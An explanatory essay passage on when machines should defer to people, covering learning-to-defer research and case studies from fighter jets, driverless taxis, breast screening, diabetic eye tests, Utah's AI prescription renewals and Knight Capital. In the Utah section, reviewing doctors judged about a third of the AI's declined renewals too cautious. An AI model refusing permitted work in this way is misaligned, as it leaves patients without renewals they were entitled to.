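A person may be much more or less accurate on one kind of case than they are on average. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, imagine software that looks for melanoma and is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the software should decide despite its low confidence. If the doctor knows another illness especially well, the software should send those cases to the doctor even when its confidence is fairly high.

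Madras and his colleagues developed learning to defer, a method that trains a machine to hand over cases based on where the person does better, as well as where the machine is uncertain. They also applied it to fairness. If a doctor's decisions are biased against one group of patients, a less biased program should hand over fewer of that group's cases.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, explain why it isn't enough to train a program normally and then compare its confidence with the expert's. In their example, a program must use a straight line to separate two classes of data points. The points come from two groups, and the expert is always right about the larger one. A program trained without the expert's answers tries to fit both groups and ends up fitting neither. If it is trained with those answers, it can learn the smaller group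 well and leave the larger one to the expert.

Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more answer the program can give. During training, that answer counts as correct whenever the expert was right. An adjustable setting lowers the weight of the examples the expert got right, so that training focuses on the ones the expert got wrong.

A program trained this way may be worse by itself than an ordinary one because it never learned part of the job, so a hospital that later removes the doctor can't assume the program will work well alone. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) points out that, conversely, the most accurate program isn't always the best one to pair with a person. It considers people who choose which cases to give to a machine and don't have time to review its decisions. A doctor who can't distinguish two kinds of case must hand over both or neither, so the machine has to perform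 well on the mixture.

Learning to defer also needs records of experts' past decisions, and it assumes that the experts will keep deciding in the same way. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changes in expert behaviour and limits on experts' availability as outside its analysis. Many tests are also artificial. Madras and his colleagues simulated their decision-makers. One test in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used three "experts" made from people's labels for small pictures, with noise added so that each had expertise in only certain categories. Such tests can show that a method finds the right expert when the experts' strengths are clear and stable, but a real radiologist may read lung scans much less accurately at the end of a night shift than on a Monday morning.

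### When the machine is confidently wrong

The cost rule fails if the machine's stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Suppose software reports a 2% chance of error on each of 1,000 scans but gets 15% of them wrong. With a threshold of 6%, it decides them all itself, at an average loss of 30 per scan. Human review would have reduced that to 12, including the cost of the review. If the software had reported 30% instead, its estimate would have been just as poor, but it would have handed the scans to a person and done no harm. Overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence because no person reviews the cases it affects.

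Engineers can reduce the problem by setting the threshold from errors measured on new cases, instead of trusting the stated probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when those probabilities contain errors, and recommends separate thresholds for different classes. For example, if software overstates the probability that scans are healthy, engineers could set a stricter threshold for "healthy" than for "diseased".

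A better threshold doesn't help much with unfamiliar cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject a case. In an ambiguous case, the evidence fits more than one answer, as with a blurred image that could show a cyst or a tumour. A novel case is unlike anything in the training data. Many common programs learn only the boundary between their categories, so they can detect ambiguity but not novelty. A program trained to separate harmless moles from melanomas may place a photograph of a fungal infection far from the boundary and label it a harmless mole with almost complete confidence.

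An organisation can therefore add a separate filter for unfamiliar cases and, as Hendrickx and colleagues describe, reject any case that fails either check. The filter might still pass a familiar-looking scan from a patient with an unusual history, because the history isn't in the image.

Two medical studies show how much a program's own confidence can help identify its failures on data from new sources. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, researchers set aside the 30% of scans on which a tumour-outlining program was least confident. This reduced the share of complete failures from 28.8% of all scans to 7.2% of those remaining. Much of the gain came from setting aside scans on which the program had outlined nothing, which a much simpler check would have caught.

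*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports a less reassuring result for gut images when their resolution changed. Keeping only the quarter of images on which the program was most confident raised its accuracy from 68% to 85%. But the program still missed 39% of the abnormal images in that quarter. Its accuracy was 85% despite these misses because it was nearly always right about the normal images.

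### Tests against human decisions

*Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD* (Rothaus, Grün and colleagues, 2026) compared software with retinal specialists at a German hospital. The patients had an eye disease in which fluid can leak under the retina, and the specialists had to decide whether each eye needed another injection. The software scored the current scan from 0 to 100, while the specialists could also see earlier scans, eyesight measurements and notes.

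The researchers then worked out what would have happened if the software had handed every scan scoring 33 to 64 to a person. They left out 17 of the 429 examinations because something other than disease activity in the scan had decided those cases. Of the remaining 412, the software would have handed over 89 (21.6%) and kept 323.

| | Scans | Software's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 89 | 22 | 25% |
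| Kept | 323 | 25 | 8% |
| All | 412 | 47 | 11% |

The 89 scans deferred because the software was uncertain included 22 of its 47 errors. Deferring 89 scans at random would have passed on only about 10. But the other 25 errors stayed with the machine, and 20 of those were patients who needed an injection and wouldn't have received a recommendation for one.

The results are probably somewhat too favorable. Rothaus and colleagues derived the limits of 33 and 64 from the same patients they used to test them. Senior specialists re-examined the cases where the software and the original doctor disagreed, but only 25 of those where they agreed, so the study would have missed most mistakes that both made. Also, in 14 of the 17 excluded cases, the software recommended an injection that the senior specialists' standard did not, for reasons that could include a patient's refusal of treatment. More careful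 analysis of the scan wouldn't have led the software to defer those 14 cases.

This study used past decisions, so no doctor received a list of deferred cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested deferral live, but with members of the public who checked whether statements were true. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing GPT-4o's assessments. The researchers used the results to design several arrangements, then tested them on new participants.

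| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without seeing its assessment | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its assessment | 74.9% |

In the last arrangement, the AI decided a case when it put the chance that the statement was true below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the rest. When review is free, the cost rule gives these limits because the AI and the people it was advising made mistakes about equally often there. Dividing the cases between the AI and people produced nearly all the gain. Showing people the AI's assessment of their cases added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

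Deferral beat full automation by only 1.6 points. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that replacing GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol would nearly eliminate that advantage. The best design would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though a much smaller one than with GPT-4o. Specialists with information the AI lacks could add more than these participants did.

How a machine hands over a case can also change the person's answer. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people did better if they knew that the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction. The paper's system decides both whether to ask a person and how to present the AI's output, and it could adapt without retraining when the penalty for asking changed. It was tested partly on recorded interactions between radiologists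 and an AI, which can't show how the radiologists would have behaved if the system had been choosing their cases.

### Too few reviewers, and only hard cases

The cost rule treats each case separately, but a reviewer who takes one case may have no time for another. If the rule selects 150 cases a day and the staff can handle 100, the organisation has to leave some with the machine, let a queue form or rush the reviews. The reviewers should then take the cases where they would reduce the expected loss most, which aren't necessarily the ones with the lowest machine confidence scores.

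Suppose the machine has a 30% chance of error on one case and the person has a 25% chance. On a second case, the machine's chance is 12% and the person's is 2%. If an error costs 200 and a review costs 2, reviewing the first case saves an average of 8 after paying for the review, and reviewing the second saves 18. A system that sorts cases only by the machine's uncertainty would prioritize the first, even though reviewing the second saves more. But if the second case took three times as long to review, reviewing the first would save more per hour.

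Reviewers who receive only difficult cases will probably make more mistakes than their past record suggests. In the fact-checking study, people who saw the AI's assessment were right 73.5% of the time overall in the first stage, but only 62% of the time when the AI put the odds at 50–50. Suppose a hospital uses its doctors' average error rate of 5% in the cost rule, but they get 20% of the deferred cases wrong. The threshold should then be 21% instead of 6%, and the hospital sends every case between the two to doctors who are likely to do worse than the machine.

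Deferral also reduces the reviewer's time by less than it reduces the number of cases. If a machine decides 80 easy cases that would take a reviewer one minute each and leaves 20 that take four minutes each, it handles 80% of the cases but only halves the reviewer's work, from 160 minutes to 80. The remaining cases are more tiring to review.

On the other hand, deferral should make errors easier to notice because they are more common among the cases people review. In the eye study, the software was wrong on about one in four of the deferred scans, compared with one in nine of all scans. Reviewers who know this have good reason to stay alert. But they may also start to see disease where there is none, or lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. New staff would have particular trouble learning the job from only the hardest fifth of cases.

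### Checking what the machine kept

A deferral system learns mostly about the cases it hands to a person. If nobody checks the others, a confident mistake goes unnoticed until it does harm, and the system has no evidence for correcting its confidence. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a version of this problem in which busy experts give delayed feedback on only some cases.

The remedy is to send reviewers a random sample of the cases the machine handled itself. The sample has to be random because staff who pick suspicious-looking cases will miss the mistakes that look normal. Reviewers should also give their own answer before they see the machine's, and preferably not know which cases are audits.

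Even a small audit can expose a common fault. In the eye study, the software was wrong on 8% of the scans it kept. A random audit of 50 of those scans would have had about a 98% chance of finding at least one error, assuming the auditors recognised every error. Rare faults require a much larger audit. By the rule of three, an organisation needs to check 3,000 cases and find no errors to show that the error rate is probably below 0.1%.

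An organisation can audit some kinds of case more heavily, such as scans from a new scanner, as long as every case has some chance of being selected. It then has to weight the results. If it checks one in 10 scans from the new scanner and one in 100 from the old one, each error it finds represents about 10 errors for the new scanner and about 100 for the old one.

Audits also let reviewers see some ordinary cases again, which may help them keep their sense of what is normal. Hospitals should budget for audits from the start, because a hospital that counts every case the machine decides alone as a saving will be tempted to drop the audits first.

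### Uncertainty or stakes?

The alternative to routing by uncertainty is to send a person the decisions that would do the most harm if wrong, whatever the machine's confidence. In the cost rule, higher stakes lower the threshold, but never below *h*. With *h* at 5% and a review cost of 2, raising the loss from 200 to 2,000 lowers the threshold from 6% to 5.1%. If the machine really is less likely to be wrong than the person, and their mistakes are equally bad, high stakes are a reason to let the machine decide.

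Routing decisions to a person by their stakes is useful because it doesn't require knowing the machine's chance of error. A hospital can identify an amputation decision without checking the software's confidence, so the rule still works when the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence. It also covers decisions that a person should make for reasons of responsibility or legitimacy, however accurate the machine is.

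The loss from a wrong decision depends partly on whether someone can reverse it. If a program wrongly moves an email to a folder that keeps it for 30 days, the loss is small as long as someone notices in time, but if the program deletes the email permanently, the loss may be total. A decision that someone could reverse but nobody will check should be treated as irreversible.

For an irreversible action, an organisation can require the person and the machine to agree. If the machine would wrongly approve 3% of harmful actions and the person 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both would approve only 0.15%. But either can also block a good action. If they wrongly refuse good actions at the same rates, they will stop about 8% of them. The arrangement therefore suits actions where doing the wrong thing is much worse than doing nothing, such as demolishing a building, but is a poor fit for emergency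 treatment.

Irons and colleagues consider stakes along with many other factors. Their 18 criteria include how much a task varies, whether workers need to keep their skills, and whether the organisation needs to do far more of the work. Each answer adds points for automation, for a person with AI support, or for closer collaboration. The criteria are weighted differently, with serious risk counting three times as much as uncertainty.

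Irons and colleagues tried the scheme on nine scientific tasks. Photographing biological specimens scored 16, the lowest total, and was the only task they marked as a good candidate for full automation. The others scored between 24 and 35. They had also classed the photography as high-stakes, but its routine nature outweighed the risk in the total. That may be sensible for photographs but would be alarming for a task that could kill someone. They accept that some factors should override the total, such as a social or ethical reason for human control. The scoring is also partly subjective, and two researchers gave opposite answers about 20% of the time before they discussed them.

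Their criteria apply to whole tasks and did not yet cover how people would handle errors. A clinic that rated "reading scans" as suitable for automation would still need a way to pick out the individual scans that a person should read. The two kinds of routing therefore work fairly well together. An organisation can first reserve for people the decisions where an error would be catastrophic or irreversible, or where a person must be responsible. For the rest, it can let the machine defer by the cost rule, with a filter for unfamiliar cases and random audits of what the machine keeps. It should set the list of reserved decisions before anyone sees the machine's confidence in a particular case, because reviewers are most tempted to trust a high score when they are busy.

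## Where have people been taken out of the loop, and was it safe?

Machines in some fighter jets, taxis, clinics and stock markets already act without waiting for a person. In most of these cases, people still do more of the job than the headlines suggest.

### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

A fighter pilot who turns too hard can black out as blood drains from the brain, and the jet may then hit the ground within seconds. Other pilots fly into the ground while awake because they are disoriented or concentrating on a target. Flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Avoiding the ground used to be entirely the pilot's job. Cockpit warnings helped, but only if the pilot could hear them and respond.

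After decades of flight tests, the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, in September 2014. The system stores a digital map of terrain height and repeatedly calculates the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment. It takes the controls only when this escape path is about to come closer to the ground than a set margin. It then flies the escape and returns control to the pilot.

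The engineers worried a lot about nuisance activations, meaning pull-ups the pilot didn't need, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way. Test pilots dived at the ground and pulled out as late as they could tolerate, which was when they had roughly a second and a half left to start a recovery. Pilots didn't find the system intrusive if it waited until they had less time than that.

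Waiting also makes the decision easier. A pilot diving from high up probably means to pull out, but if the pilot still hasn't done so at the last moment, something is almost certainly wrong. If the system does activate by mistake, it usually causes only a brief, unwanted climb. The drawback of waiting is that a small error in the map or in the jet's estimated position can use up the remaining margin.

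Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system saved two pilots in its first four months. It pulled the first out of a steep strafing dive a split second before impact. In 2020, two pilots blacked out on separate flights over a Nevada training range, and the system took over at about 2,600 feet and 4,000 feet. Both pilots regained consciousness during the climb and helped complete it, according to Popular Science. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that the system has saved 12 jets and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that it has also saved three F-22s.

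These counts depend on investigators' judgement that the jet would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is hard to dispute when the pilot was unconscious, but less certain when the pilot was awake and might still have pulled up. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these ground collisions, which would be about 74% of all F-16 deaths. This is an estimate of what the system can do, not a measured fall in deaths.

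Defence Blog notes that the system works without any action from the pilot, who can still override it. When it takes over, the pilot is therefore briefly on the loop if conscious and out of it if not. The pilot is in charge for the rest of the flight, and the machine steps in only when the pilot has almost certainly failed, which reverses the usual roles of person and machine.

### Waymo's driverless taxis

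Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, has replaced the driver for whole journeys. It tested its cars for years with a person behind the wheel. Its cars had covered about 20 million miles on public roads by early 2020. That October, Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area, and it has since added cities gradually.

Waymo's latest published comparison covers more than 220 million miles without a driver, up to the end of March 2026. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the percentage reductions in crashes, and EVwire gives the number of crashes avoided. Dividing the number avoided by the percentage reduction gives a rough estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Subtracting the number avoided from that estimate gives roughly how many Waymo's cars had.

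| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 94% | 45 | about 48 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 306 | about 373 | about 67 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 707 | about 862 | about 155 |

Three serious crashes is a small number. If Waymo's cars covered the same distance again, they could plausibly have as many as nine by chance alone, so the true reduction could be nearer 80% than 94%. Either would be a big improvement on human drivers.

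Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers on ordinary roads, excluding freeways, in the areas where the cars operate. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come mainly from police reports, and people often don't report minor crashes, so the researchers must estimate how many are missing. This makes the figure for crashes with any injury easier to dispute than those for airbag deployments and serious injuries, because such severe crashes rarely go unreported.

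Outsiders can check only part of this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, explains why in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The federal crash database was designed mainly for tracking defects and enforcing recalls. Companies have to report crashes to it, but not how far their cars have driven. Waymo volunteers its mileage and its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate the competitors' crash rates. The institute nevertheless accepts that Waymo's cars crash less often than people. Hawkins reports that some safety advocates still call Waymo's data incomplete.

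Waymo compares its cars with average human driving, which includes drunk and exhausted drivers and cars without modern safety equipment. A sober professional in a new car would be harder to beat. But the average is a reasonable comparison for predicting what happens when driverless taxis replace a typical mixture of trips.

The record is weaker on deaths, because 220 million miles, even without any deaths, would fall short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, including several after Waymo had updated the software to prevent it. Waymo issued a recall that December.

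### The people a driverless taxi still needs

Waymo still employs people to help its cars remotely. When a car can't interpret a scene, such as a confusing row of cones, it can send a question to a remote worker. The worker answers or suggests a route, but the car still drives itself. Workers therefore help with a few slow decisions but not with emergency braking.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how this arrangement can fail. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker first. With lights out across much of the city, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service. Stopping to wait for remote help is sensible when one car has a problem, but it works much less well when hundreds have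 the same problem at once, because the company can't keep enough staff on hand for every blackout.

Cruise, a competitor controlled by General Motors, had a worse failure. Earlier in 2023, it had announced that its cars had fewer than half as many collisions over their first million driverless miles as human drivers would have had. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, as it was programmed to do in that situation, and dragged her about 20 feet.

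The car's fallback after a crash was to pull over, which is safe after most collisions but very dangerous when a person is under the car. A human driver would very likely have known that they had hit someone and stayed where they were. Cruise's average crash rate could not have revealed this fault, because pulling over was dangerous only in a very unusual situation.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024. It is hard to know whether Cruise would have survived if it had been open about the crash. But its critics had a new reason to doubt everything else it had published, and much of the evidence for driverless cars comes from the companies that sell the rides.

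### Breast screening with fewer readers

In Sweden's breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, led from Lund University, tested whether AI could decide which scans needed both of them. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans.

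Earlier research had mostly run such software on old scans with known outcomes. The MASAI team published interim safety results in 2023 while it was still following the women. The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, while the number of cancers found at screening rose by 29%. ecancer adds that the rate of false positives didn't rise. But finding more cancers doesn't prove that the radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones, so the main test was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Some of these cancers grow between screenings, while others were already visible on the earlier scan.

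HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women against 93. The difference of 11 women, which news reports described as a 12% reduction, could easily be chance. The results are compatible with anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial is good evidence that removing most of the second readings didn't cause a large rise in missed cancers, but it doesn't show that AI reduced them. AusDoc also reports 21% fewer large tumours and 27% fewer of certain more aggressive types, but these figures are based on even fewer women.

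The additional cancers found at screening are also hard to interpret. Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers, 76 more than the 262 found in the other group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the 76 would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within the following two years. Radiologists might have found some of them at the next screening, when they would have been larger and perhaps harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. We can't tell from the number of interval cancers how many there were of each.

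MASAI removed a second opinion but kept a person in the loop, since at least one radiologist read every scan. The trial also added marks to the riskier scans, which may have made up for the missing second reader, so a clinic that adopted single reading without the marks couldn't expect the same results. Vara's software goes further than anything MASAI tested because it closes some exams by itself.

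### An eye test with no eye doctor

People with diabetes need regular checks of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because the disease can damage the retina's blood vessels and cause blindness with little early warning. Eye specialists traditionally do these checks, but many patients never make the appointment.

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system that could diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, without a specialist looking at the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes with a specified camera. The software refers the patient to a specialist, recommends another test in 12 months, or reports that the photographs aren't good enough. It covers only adults with diabetes who haven't already been diagnosed with retinopathy.

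Michael Abràmoff, the eye specialist who founded the company, and his colleagues tested the software on 900 patients at ten American clinics, comparing its results with those of an expert reading centre that had more detailed images. Few of the organisations that promise to remove people once the AI is good enough have defined that standard as precisely as the company and the regulator did. They agreed in advance that the software must detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild disease and clear at least 82.5% of the others. Among the 819 patients with complete results, it detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%.

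The software still misses about one affected patient in eight. About 24% of the trial's patients had the disease. In a group of 1,000 like them, the software would clear roughly 720, of whom about 31, or one in 23, would have the disease. It usually develops over years, so another test 12 months later limits the harm, but retesting helps less if the software misses the same kind of damage each time.

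The software should also be compared with what would happen without it. In a 2024 trial, Risa Wolf and colleagues studied 164 young people with diabetes, younger than the patients in the original authorisation. Everyone offered the AI test on the spot completed it, but only 22% of those referred to a specialist had an eye exam within six months. An imperfect test can therefore prevent more blindness than an excellent one if more patients take it. That benefit depends on follow-up, because the software can't treat anyone. The company also accepted liability for diagnostic errors when clinics used the software as intended.

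### Utah's AI prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah moved from diagnosis to treatment, at least formally, when it began a 12-month pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The state used a "regulatory sandbox", a program that temporarily waives certain rules so that companies can test new technology. Patients pay $4 and answer questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the treatment still works. The AI can't start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled drugs, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

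The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out a plan to remove doctors from AI prescription renewals in three phases. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, doctors review renewals soon after the AI issues them, and in the third they check only random samples. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in phase two. Healthesystems, which describes the contract, agrees with the state that doctors must review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals. If the company checked only 10% of 1,000 renewals, nobody would check the other 900.

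In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, and the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer about the risk to patients that month, but it gave no evidence about how safe the AI would be without the doctors.

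Doctronic's results from the first five months, reported by Fierce Healthcare, provide some evidence about the AI's performance. It recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The second doctor saw only cases that the first hadn't approved, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and relied on information that the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new illness, the AI and both doctors could agree and be wrong.

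The AI didn't renew the other 28% of requests. Doctors considered 31% of those decisions too cautious, which is roughly 9% of all requests. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save patients trouble, but a looser threshold would also let through more renewals that a doctor would have stopped, so the earlier agreement rates would no longer apply.

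Later figures were less impressive. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports data that the public radio station KUER published in October. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both doctors disagreed with the AI. If those 13 were among the renewals the AI completed, they make up at least 2% of that group. Ten volunteer clinicians were only then reviewing the company's figures for the state.

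The pilot was also far from removing doctors. To leave phase one, the AI had to complete 250 renewals in each of nine classes of medicine (Deseret News, 2026). Fewer than 600 renewals could have met that requirement in at most two classes. In July, doctors were still reviewing every order, but the company expected to move to full automation soon (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Even after 250 renewals in a class without a serious error, a serious error rate of up to 1.2% would still be possible in that class.

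The information the AI lacks may matter more than the number of renewals. Some medicines on its list require blood tests to be used safely. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public documents to show that the AI had access to test results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which is in charge of the pilot, considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to patients' records, and looked at how much information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is reasonable because a hurried doctor may not open the file either, although a doctor who knows the patient may remember the blood test.

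In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. It also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. So neither the safety of the AI acting alone nor its value to patients is known yet.

Utah has meanwhile widened its experiments. In October it authorised a way for AI to issue first-time acne prescriptions, though a doctor must review each one, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). On 24 November it published a draft law on clinical AI for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) lists what the draft would refuse to count as "meaningful review":

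- checking only a sample of the outputs
- checking an output after it has reached the patient
- confirming only that the system ran or that somebody completed a form
- letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it
- giving the clinician too many outputs, or too little time or information, to judge each one.

By this definition, phases two and three of the pilot would have no meaningful review. The draft would still permit such systems under a sandbox agreement, but whoever controls one could face malpractice claims, as a health care provider can. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of the parties in control. At present, responsibility is spread among the developer, a contracted doctor, the state, the pharmacy and the patient, according to the *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and the state's agreement preserves patients' legal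 remedies, but the company's terms cap damages and require individual arbitration.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. Traders once sent orders to exchanges themselves, but by 2012 Knight's software was splitting customers' large orders into small ones and sending them out far faster than anyone could approve them. Employees could stop the software if they noticed a problem, so they were on the loop at best.

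In a 2013 order, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, described what went wrong. Before a change at the New York Stock Exchange on 1 August 2012, a Knight technician installed new code on seven servers but forgot the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused an old software switch, which on the eighth server still activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending small orders once they added up to the customer's large one. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that kept count, without testing whether Power Peg still worked, so when customers' orders reached the eighth server, it kept buying and selling.

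In about 45 minutes, Knight's trading system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The company lost over $460 million. The exchanges cancelled the trades in only six of the stocks. New investors rescued the company within days, and a competitor bought it the following year.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Before trading began, the system sent them 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then began running Power Peg too, which made the losses worse.

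Knight's employees had 45 minutes, more time than many pilots get in an emergency, but they spent it trying to understand the fault while the software kept trading. A person who must diagnose a fault before stopping a machine has much less control than one who can stop it first and investigate later.

An automatic limit would have worked far better. Knight had a limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to the software that sent the orders. The company ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If those positions built up at a steady rate, a $50 million cap would have stopped the software in about 20 seconds, without anyone having to understand Power Peg. Knight would still have lost money, but it would probably have survived.

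### Which conditions recur

The table rates each case on seven conditions that people often propose for taking a person out of the loop. The ratings are rough, and the Utah column describes a pilot in which doctors were still involved in most renewals.

| Condition | F-16 | Waymo | Cruise | MASAI | Eye test | Utah | Knight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded operating conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
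| Known human baseline | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Quick feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reversible or limited harm | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Fallback that works | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Continued monitoring | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Clear liability | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

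The F-16 system, Waymo, MASAI and the eye test are the successes so far. All four have bounded operating conditions, a fallback that usually works, at least some monitoring, and some measure of how well people do the job. Bounded conditions are not enough by themselves, because Cruise had them too, and so to some extent did the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft.

Quick feedback and reversible harm seem less essential. The MASAI team had to wait two years to count interval cancers, but it planned for that from the start and kept a radiologist on every scan in the meantime. A death in a Waymo crash is irreversible, and the company needed a record of many millions of miles to make up for that. Strength in one condition can apparently compensate for weakness in another. Clear liability didn't prevent either failure. Knight had good reason to be careful, since the money it lost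 was its own.

In the four successes, people also gave up only part of the job. A pilot still flies the F-16, remote workers still respond to requests for help from Waymo's cars, a radiologist still reads every MASAI scan, and a specialist still treats the patients with eye disease. In three of the four, the human alternative was also fairly weak: an unconscious pilot, an average driver, or an eye exam that most patients would have skipped. The exception, MASAI, compared AI-supported screening with readings by two radiologists, and it also made the smallest change.

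### How much seven cases can prove

These cases prove that people can safely leave some decisions to a machine, but they can't show which conditions made it safe. Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and there are only seven cases. Several conditions also tend to occur together. A company careful enough to measure the human baseline will probably build a decent fallback too, and that care may matter more than any single item in the table.

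These cases are also a biased sample. As with the air-defence cases, people remember the disasters, and the makers of the successful systems had good reason to publicise their results. A program that makes slightly worse decisions than the clerks it replaced would attract neither kind of attention, and there may be many such programs.

Hindsight affects the ratings as well. Before October 2023, an assessor would probably have given Cruise a "yes" for its fallback, because its cars pulled over after a collision, as intended. Knight had staff, warning emails and a limit on the account, so it might have passed on monitoring. In both cases the safeguard existed, but nobody had tested it against the failure that happened. Cruise could have put a dummy under a car on a closed track and watched what the car did next. Knight could have left old code on one test server and timed how long its staff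 took to stop the orders.

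## Can people supervise AI agents that outpace them?

The machines in most of the earlier cases make one decision at a time, such as whether a scan looks normal. An AI agent fixing a fault in a company's software may take hundreds of actions, including reading files, running commands, installing packages and sending the result to a shared server.

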